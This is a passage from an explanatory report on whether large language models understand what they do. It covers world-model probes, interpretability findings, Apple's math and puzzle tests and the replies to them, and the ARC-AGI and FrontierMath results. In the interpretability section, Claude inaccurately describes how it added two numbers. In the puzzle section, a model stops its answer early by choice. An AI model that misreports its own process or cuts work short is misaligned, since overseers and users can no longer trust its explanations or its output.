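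| Compression score | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction score (share of true differences found) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 66% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 6% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 93% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 51% |

The drop to 66% is worse than it looks, because a single detour was probably enough to ruin most routes where one occurred. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a typical route has a little under 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of such routes contain no detour (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68), which is close to the share the network completed.

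Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the networks' directions. Their method added a nonexistent street only when it could not draw a route without one. The map still contained streets that ran east but were labelled north-west in the network's directions, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random mistakes could not explain this, because when the researchers added mistakes at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

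The impossible map printed in the paper comes from the network trained on random walks, which coped well with detours until they became very frequent. The results therefore don't clearly support the common claim that the impossible map caused the failures on detours. An incoherent map is a reason to expect trouble somewhere, but it can't be used to predict where or how much.

The variety of the training data seems to matter more. The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored well on the same tests. Another version, which Li and colleagues had trained on expert games, failed both tests and went wrong as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. Expert players reach only a small share of the possible positions, just as taxi drivers in a hurry take only a small share of the possible routes. The text that LLMs learn from is also selective, so it may leave similar gaps.

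Vafa and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in LLMs by giving several of them puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which clues could be added. It scored 21% on compression, the measure of whether a model treats such sets of clues as equivalent.

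### Orbits without Newton's law

A street map has thousands of parts, but Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Johannes Kepler had already described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would get as far as Newton.

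Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn this. After seeing 1% of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

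In a larger experiment, the researchers used software to search for a short formula that fit the network's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The formula search did not cause this failure, because it recovered Newton's law all five times when they applied it to a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

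Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial LLMs from 2025. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and a second value at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing values. The researchers described the planet and its sun in the prompt but did not mention that the second value was a force.

Anyone who thinks of gravity can easily find the missing value. In the sample prompt, the sun is at the origin, and the value at position (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3. Multiplying it by the value gives about 0.02118, and under Newton's law this product stays the same along the whole orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, so the missing value is 0.02118 / 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

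The three models gave mostly poor answers. They could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit network's failure to its training setup, in which Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, two neighbouring positions were therefore as unrelated as any two words. Liu and colleagues examined the finished network and found that training had only partly corrected this. A network that represents positions inaccurately can't reliably calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on their square.

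The researchers trained new networks on ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. They measured how well linear probes could recover physical quantities from the activations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse better when the network could use 100 past positions (0.998, compared with about 0.9 for two), but they recovered the force better when it could use only two (0.999, compared with about 0.9 for 100).

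Two positions favour Newton's approach because over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only the current and previous positions has to work out a. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and extend the curve.

Liu and colleagues therefore give a less damning explanation of how a network can predict orbits without representing forces. Their long-memory networks had learned Kepler's model, which is a good one. Those networks also predicted better than the ones that represented forces, so rewarding accurate prediction does not by itself favour Newton's deeper theory. But Kepler's model would be little use if a second star passed through the system, whereas Newton's would still apply.

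The reply is limited because every orbit in the new experiments had the same central mass, so position alone determined the acceleration. Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses, and two positions are not enough to work out an unknown mass. The new evidence also comes from probes, which provide the weaker evidence in the Othello work.

### Concepts and calculations in full-size models

In a full-size LLM, researchers search for whatever the activations represent, because there is no single board or formula to look for. Single neurons are a poor guide, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, then check which texts make each feature active.

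*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is the same kind of evidence as editing the Othello board, because in both cases changing the representation changed the model's behaviour.

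A feature shows what a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to follow that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the model, traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and checked the result by suppressing or boosting those features in the original model.

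When Claude added 36 + 59, researchers found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from 6 + 9. If the estimate is within five of 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, but learned a different way to add during training.

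In another example, a model planned ahead. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore choose an early token to suit a later one. This rebuts the argument that LLMs cannot pursue goals because they only ever pick the next word. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and the result does not show that a model can plan weeks of work.

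In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied how several other LLMs do arithmetic and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Most of the models' accuracy came from a small set of neurons. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and made certain answers more likely. These effects usually added up to the right answer, though no single neuron produced it alone.

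Despite the disparaging name, this fits the Anthropic result, in which the model also combines partial methods, estimating the size of a sum and working out its last digit, to get the right answer. Both findings rule out a simple table of memorized sums, but neither shows the general procedure that a child learns, which works for numbers of any length because the child repeats the same step for each column. A collection of rules tied to particular ranges may not work outside those ranges.

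These methods also have weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still disagree about how far sparse autoencoders find the features a model actually uses. Some features stop working outside the data used to find them, and others are statistical artefacts.

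### What the mixture shows about understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature unites many descriptions of the same thing, as with the bridge. It has "state-of-the-world" understanding when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces separate facts with a compact rule that generates them. They argue that LLMs have internal structures that can support all three, alongside cruder shortcuts.

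The evidence for the lower two levels is good. When researchers altered the Golden Gate feature and the Othello board inside the models, the outputs changed to match, and a system that only counted which words occur together would not need either. The evidence for principles is weaker. Small networks sometimes memorize their training examples for a long time and then abruptly start to solve new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside. Researchers call this "grokking", and it shows that training can lead to a rule. The orbit and arithmetic results show that training often stops short of a rule, at something that predicts well enough.

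On the model-based account, the claim that LLMs understand nothing is false, but the same model may represent one subject well and another badly. Keller and Eisenmann report, for example, that GPT-3.5 could follow a story about someone misled by the label on a bag of popcorn, but often went wrong when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. Later research found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the prompt spelled out that people can see through such a bag, so the models could represent beliefs but had been missing that fact.

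These findings weaken both arguments that start from the premise that AI systems lack understanding. People who want light regulation cannot assume that an LLM contains only word statistics. The case for strict regulation has better support, since a model can represent the usual case soundly and still fail after one detour, but that support comes from the model's understanding being partial rather than absent.

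### Whether regulators could certify a system from the inside

A regulator who wanted to certify a system by looking inside it would first have to specify what should be there. That is possible for some tasks. For example, software that recommends drug doses should represent the patient's weight and kidney function, and inspectors could edit those internal values to see whether the dose changed correctly. It is much harder to say what internal structure would show that a model will never help someone build a weapon or act against its operator. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who use probes must know in advance what they are looking for.

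Even where the regulator has a specification, both passes and failures can mislead. The taxi network trained on shortest routes almost always chose a legal turn, and a probe could usually find its location, yet a single detour often made it fail. An inspector who used only the first linear probes on Othello-GPT would have wrongly concluded that it had no readily usable representation of the board. Inspectors would also need more access than outsiders usually get. Vafa and colleagues could not run their full test on the three commercial LLMs because the models are proprietary and the test was too expensive.

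Regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that the medicines are safe and effective. They could judge AI systems by trials too, but a trial is informative only if it resembles later use. The taxi network would have scored 99% in a trial without detours. Internal evidence can help inspectors choose better trials. A compression score of 10% would have given them a reason to test detours before any driver relied on the network.

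This matters most immediately for rules that require AI systems to explain their decisions, because a model's explanation can be wrong about how it reached its answer. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 the way people do, but it had used a different method. A bank could likewise give a loan applicant a chatbot's fluent explanation for a rejection that reveals nothing about the real reason. An inspector would have much better evidence of that reason if suppressing the model's representation of the applicant's postcode changed the decision, provided the inspector had found the right feature.

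## Apple's tests of mathematical and puzzle reasoning

On the ability-based account, understanding depends on whether a model still gets the right answer when a familiar problem changes. Researchers at Apple tested this in two widely quoted papers, one on school mathematics in October 2024 and one on logic puzzles in June 2025, and argued in both that the leading models of the time fell short of real reasoning. Both papers drew objections, some of which the researchers accepted.

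### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. By 2024 the best models answered about 95% of its test questions correctly, but the questions had been public since 2021 and might have ended up in training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates that software could fill with new names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and gave the tests to 25 models.

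They also made some questions longer. In one, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the total is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A harder version lowers the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, for a total of 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. The hardest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the call costs $18.

In a last variant, GSM-NoOp, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is

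44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
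| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Gemma 2B, the weakest model, already scored so low that its score could not fall much. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell by 67 points when the questions contained an irrelevant clause. The strongest model, o1-preview, handled the longer questions well but still fell by almost 19 points on the questions with irrelevant clauses. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

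The evidence from changing names and numbers is weak. A score on 100 questions depends partly on luck, so a model that can solve 81% of such questions will typically score about four points above or below that. Phi-3-mini's fall from 85% to 80.7% is about this size. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original questions as exact. They now acknowledge, as critics had argued, that the drops are not statistically significant after allowing for chance in that score too. They reply that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve every renamed copy, so any variation counts against the model. That standard is very strict, since people also make slips.

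*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated this part of the study. All 15 models it compared again scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, but ten of them dropped by less than Apple had reported. The largest drop Apple reported for these models, Gemma 7B's fall from 50% to 25.6%, almost disappeared in the repeat, where the model fell from 48% to 47.7%. Apple's results list the same 25.6% for a differently trained version of Gemma 7B, so someone may have copied the figure into the wrong row.

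The drops in accuracy when irrelevant clauses are added are too large to be luck, but some of the questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reasonable person might assume it matters, especially in a school problem, where the numbers usually do. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so nobody knows how many of these errors people would also make. Ambiguity does not explain other errors. One question gives today's prices for some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what the buyer should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

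### Four puzzles of adjustable difficulty

The second paper dealt with reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules. They chose four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
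- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones, using one empty space.
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Tower of Hanoi attracted the most argument. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks,

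M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five disks therefore take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The rule stays simple, but the list of moves roughly doubles with each disk.

The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. They ran each model 25 times at each level of difficulty, and software checked every move. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used less text. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero, a collapse that began at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi.

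The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse it unexpectedly began to shrink, although the models had room to reason for much longer. This was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. The models also made their first mistakes at odd places. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, although the same procedure solves both.

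Shojaee and colleagues then put solution procedures for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompts. Accuracy hardly changed. They took this to mean that the models could not reliably carry out steps even when they did not have to discover them. This is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt contained the full recursive method. It is much less convincing for Checker Jumping, where the procedure was to try possible moves and back up after a dead end, so the model still had to search for the solution.

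### Whether the puzzles were a fair test

The best-known reply came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen (2025) argued that most of the failures resulted from the experiment's design. His reply is a short comment with a few preliminary trials, and he credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

His first objection concerns the length of the answers. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move. At that rate, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, twelve about 41,000 and thirteen about 82,000, so a model could not list all the moves for thirteen. But the collapse came at about eight disks, which need only 2,550 tokens. An early version of the reply put the limit much lower because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected this and now says that the models stop early by choice.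 He quotes one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

Some answers may have stopped early, but that cannot explain an illegal move. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came about 40 moves into the 255-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than twelve disks from their revised paper, and the main result remained. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), another team set a limit of 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, and no answer reached it.

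Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length objection more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

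This leaves the possibility that small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake per move would get more than nine in ten 255-move solutions wrong. Models would then be somewhat unreliable at every puzzle size, with no particular point at which their reasoning breaks down. But this cannot account for Apple's River Crossing results, where models failed on a puzzle with an 11-move solution.

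Lawsen's second objection, about River Crossing, is correct. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the original paper marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases. They point out that the models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on most of them, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings without ever separating an actor from their agent. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which has few solutions and no such routine. The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty,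 and the results for three pairs probably reflect the particular models Apple tested.

For his third objection, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. He infers that they understand the solution and fail only at writing out every move. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Lawsen also says he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

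After these corrections, there is good evidence that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure without outside help, even when the procedure was simple and they had ample space. This fits research on how models do arithmetic internally, which found that they often combine partial methods and lack a general rule. The evidence does not support the paper's suggestion that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", because Shojaee and colleagues tested a handful of models from a single period, and a fundamental barrier would have to hold for later models too.

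### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Apple's tests do not show whether a model that fails has misunderstood the problem or only made a mistake while solving it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for a kind of misunderstanding that they think people do not have in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which are façades with nothing behind them.

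Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people's misunderstandings follow patterns, which a few well-chosen questions can reveal. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake whenever they define, write or judge one. The researchers call a set of questions a "keystone" if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. If models can do this, the doubt about GPT-4's bar exam score extends to any exam designed for people.

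The researchers tested whether models that could define a concept could also apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to recognise examples, produce their own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when recognising examples. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale where guessing, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that they did not.

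In a further test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini. Reasoning models may therefore be more consistent, although o3-mini did badly on another test in which models graded their own answers to exam-style questions.

The claim about people is the weak point. Mancoridis and colleagues describe errors they think no one who understood a concept would make, but they report no scores for people on the same tasks. Plenty of students can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot it in a friend's story. The paper shows convincingly that a model's ability to define a concept is poor evidence that it can use it, but not that people are free of the same problem. Either way, an inspector who asks a medical chatbot to explain a drug interaction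 learns little about whether it will notice one in a patient's list of prescriptions.

### Results from newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies. There seem to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026 on GSM-NoOp or on Apple's four puzzles, so the best evidence comes from similar tests, some of which used models from 2025.

Irrelevant information has become less of a problem for stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 school problems with distracting text added. Performance collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and not for the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), a study of reasoning about causes, irrelevant text hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. It affected the smaller Gemini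 2.5 Flash-Lite more, but the effect was much weaker when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

Progress on trick questions has been uneven. In *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93% on questions overloaded with red herrings, while GPT-4o mini scored 40%. But on questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-4o mini had the highest score, 73%, and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning had the lowest, 47%. The scores move in steps of about seven points, so each is probably based on few answers, but the reversal is large. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a newer model is better at everything.

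A newer model may also score lower than an older one because it reasons less. On 108 abstract puzzles in *A2RBench* (2026), GPT-5 solved 38% and the later GPT-5.4 only 23%, but GPT-5.4 used less than a third as many tokens. GPT-5.4 might have done better with more reasoning, so the result may not hold under other settings.

Models also still sometimes give wrong explanations for correct answers. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 on classical syllogisms, short arguments of the form "all A are B, no B are C". When long strings of random symbols replaced the ordinary words, GPT-5 judged every case correctly, but its explanation was wrong in roughly 10% of them.

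Testers seem to have blamed a model for their own mistake in at least one case besides the unsolvable boat puzzles. Early versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of rules with nested exceptions, reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 cases right when set to reason briefly. When the testers reran the cases, the model got all 11 right. They withdrew the claim and now think a fault in their test software probably caused the low score. A regulator who relied on the first result might have restricted the model for a weakness it did not have.

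### From puzzles to claims about risk

*The Illusion of Thinking* quickly reached the newspapers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do" in the *Guardian*, and Christopher Mims published "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon" in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, critics treated the results as proof that reasoning models were mere stochastic parrots, while defenders dismissed the experiments as flawed.

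The comparison with children overstates human ability. A child can solve the puzzle with three or four disks on a table, but few adults could write out 255 moves without an error and without looking at the disks. The inference about superintelligence is more reasonable. If reasoning models had stopped improving at long tasks, that would have been evidence for slower progress. But the paper tested models at only one point in time, so it could not show whether they had stopped improving. It also did not examine what an attacker could already do with existing models.

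The study also excluded tools on purpose. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses software to a student who wants a computer to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. This is a good reason to forbid tools in a study of reasoning. But someone assessing risk needs to know what a model can do with tools, because criminals and companies will both let it use whatever software helps. A model that goes wrong after 40 moves can write a ten-line program that makes all 32,767 moves without a mistake. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, Apple tested trained systems, while most of the danger and usefulness come from embedded ones.

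However, tools do not fix every failure in these studies. If a model misreads the kiwi problem, it will write a program that calculates 44 + 58 + 88 − 5, and the program will do that arithmetic correctly but return the wrong answer, 185. Whether such an error matters depends on how easily it is noticed. An agent trying to break into a server usually finds out at once when a command fails, and it can try another. A nurse may have no reason to doubt a wrong dose calculated by a hospital's software. The hospital should therefore test the software on patient records full of irrelevant detail, because a calculation tool will not remove irrelevant numbers that the model has included.

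## The ARC-AGI puzzles and research mathematics

School word problems and the Tower of Hanoi appear all over the internet, so a model may have trained on many examples of them before anyone tests it. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a test that nobody could practise for. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. These puzzles and research mathematics provide much of the recent evidence on whether leading models can solve problems that are new to them.

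### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the more intelligent one needed less practice and prior knowledge. Skill alone is not evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase it by adding training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well learned the game using an ability that also works on other things, while a chess program may play better and be unable to learn anything else.

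Each ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and its output, followed by a new input. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing output. In one puzzle, the input contains several small shapes and the rule is to pick the shape that appears most often. If the new grid held three crosses, two squares and a ring, the answer would be the cross. The solver must choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right, and it has three tries.

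Remembering this answer does not help with the next puzzle, which has a different rule. Chollet designed most of the puzzles by hand because a solver could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. He kept 200 of the 1,000 private. The puzzles require no language and only the basic knowledge that psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects still exist when something covers them.

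Chollet also acknowledged that nobody had shown that a high ARC score predicts success at anything else, and that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He thought a program that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this "highly speculative".

### Three versions and their scores

| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
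|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few grids | About 20% (2020) | 75.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. For years afterwards, larger language models made little difference. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests, says that models which answer without reasoning first still do badly on the original puzzles. The breakthrough came from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored 75.7% in December 2024 and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation, according to Chollet's announcement. People who had said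 that LLMs could never solve such puzzles were wrong, and so were people who had expected bigger pre-training runs to be enough.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, so people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that panels of people could solve every puzzle but the average person scored 60%. The leading score of July 2026 is therefore well above the average person's.

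ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experiment. The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI took:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the AI's number of actions and h is the number that a typical successful person needed. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

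The launch score of 0.50%, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved, therefore does not mean that the model finished one game in 200. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using 3.65 times as many actions as a person, would get the same score:

(1/3.65)² × 1/15 ≈ 0.005.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's July 2026 article *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the public games are easier than the ones used for official scores. If the estimate is roughly right, the 62.7% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored in September was better than an average person would have done.

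### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

A model plays a game through a program called a harness, which sends it the current grid, passes its chosen action back to the game and controls how much of the history it sees next time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condense the history when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

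TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning setting was "none".

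OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. Under the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action. It also lost its oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so it had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Standard harness is the right one for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapter is a better guide to what customers and criminals can do, since OpenAI says it uses the same features in its own products. The scores of early 2026 probably reflected the harness to some extent, and not just the limit of what AI could do. But a better harness does not always help. In the foundation's own trials, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%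 on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another.

With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected that an AI might eventually finish the games but would need to explore much more than a person.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. In one game it kept a shorthand record of the lengths of several moving parts, the position of each control and the changes it still had to make. ARC Prize describes this as a symbolic world model. A model's description of its own work can be wrong, as when Claude described adding two numbers by a method it had not used. But Astra had to rely on its notes in the Standard harness because they were the main thing it could carry forward, so they probably reflected what it had learned about the game.

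Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the contest that ended in December. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%, and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter.

### Research mathematics

Mathematics is another source of problems that are new to a model, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody has found yet. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, comes close to this by using unpublished problems whose answers software can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems.

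When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the strongest models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98%.

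In June 2026 Epoch fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But the errors cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved the rest would have scored 58%. A more serious concern is that OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so its results there are less independent than results on problems it has never seen.

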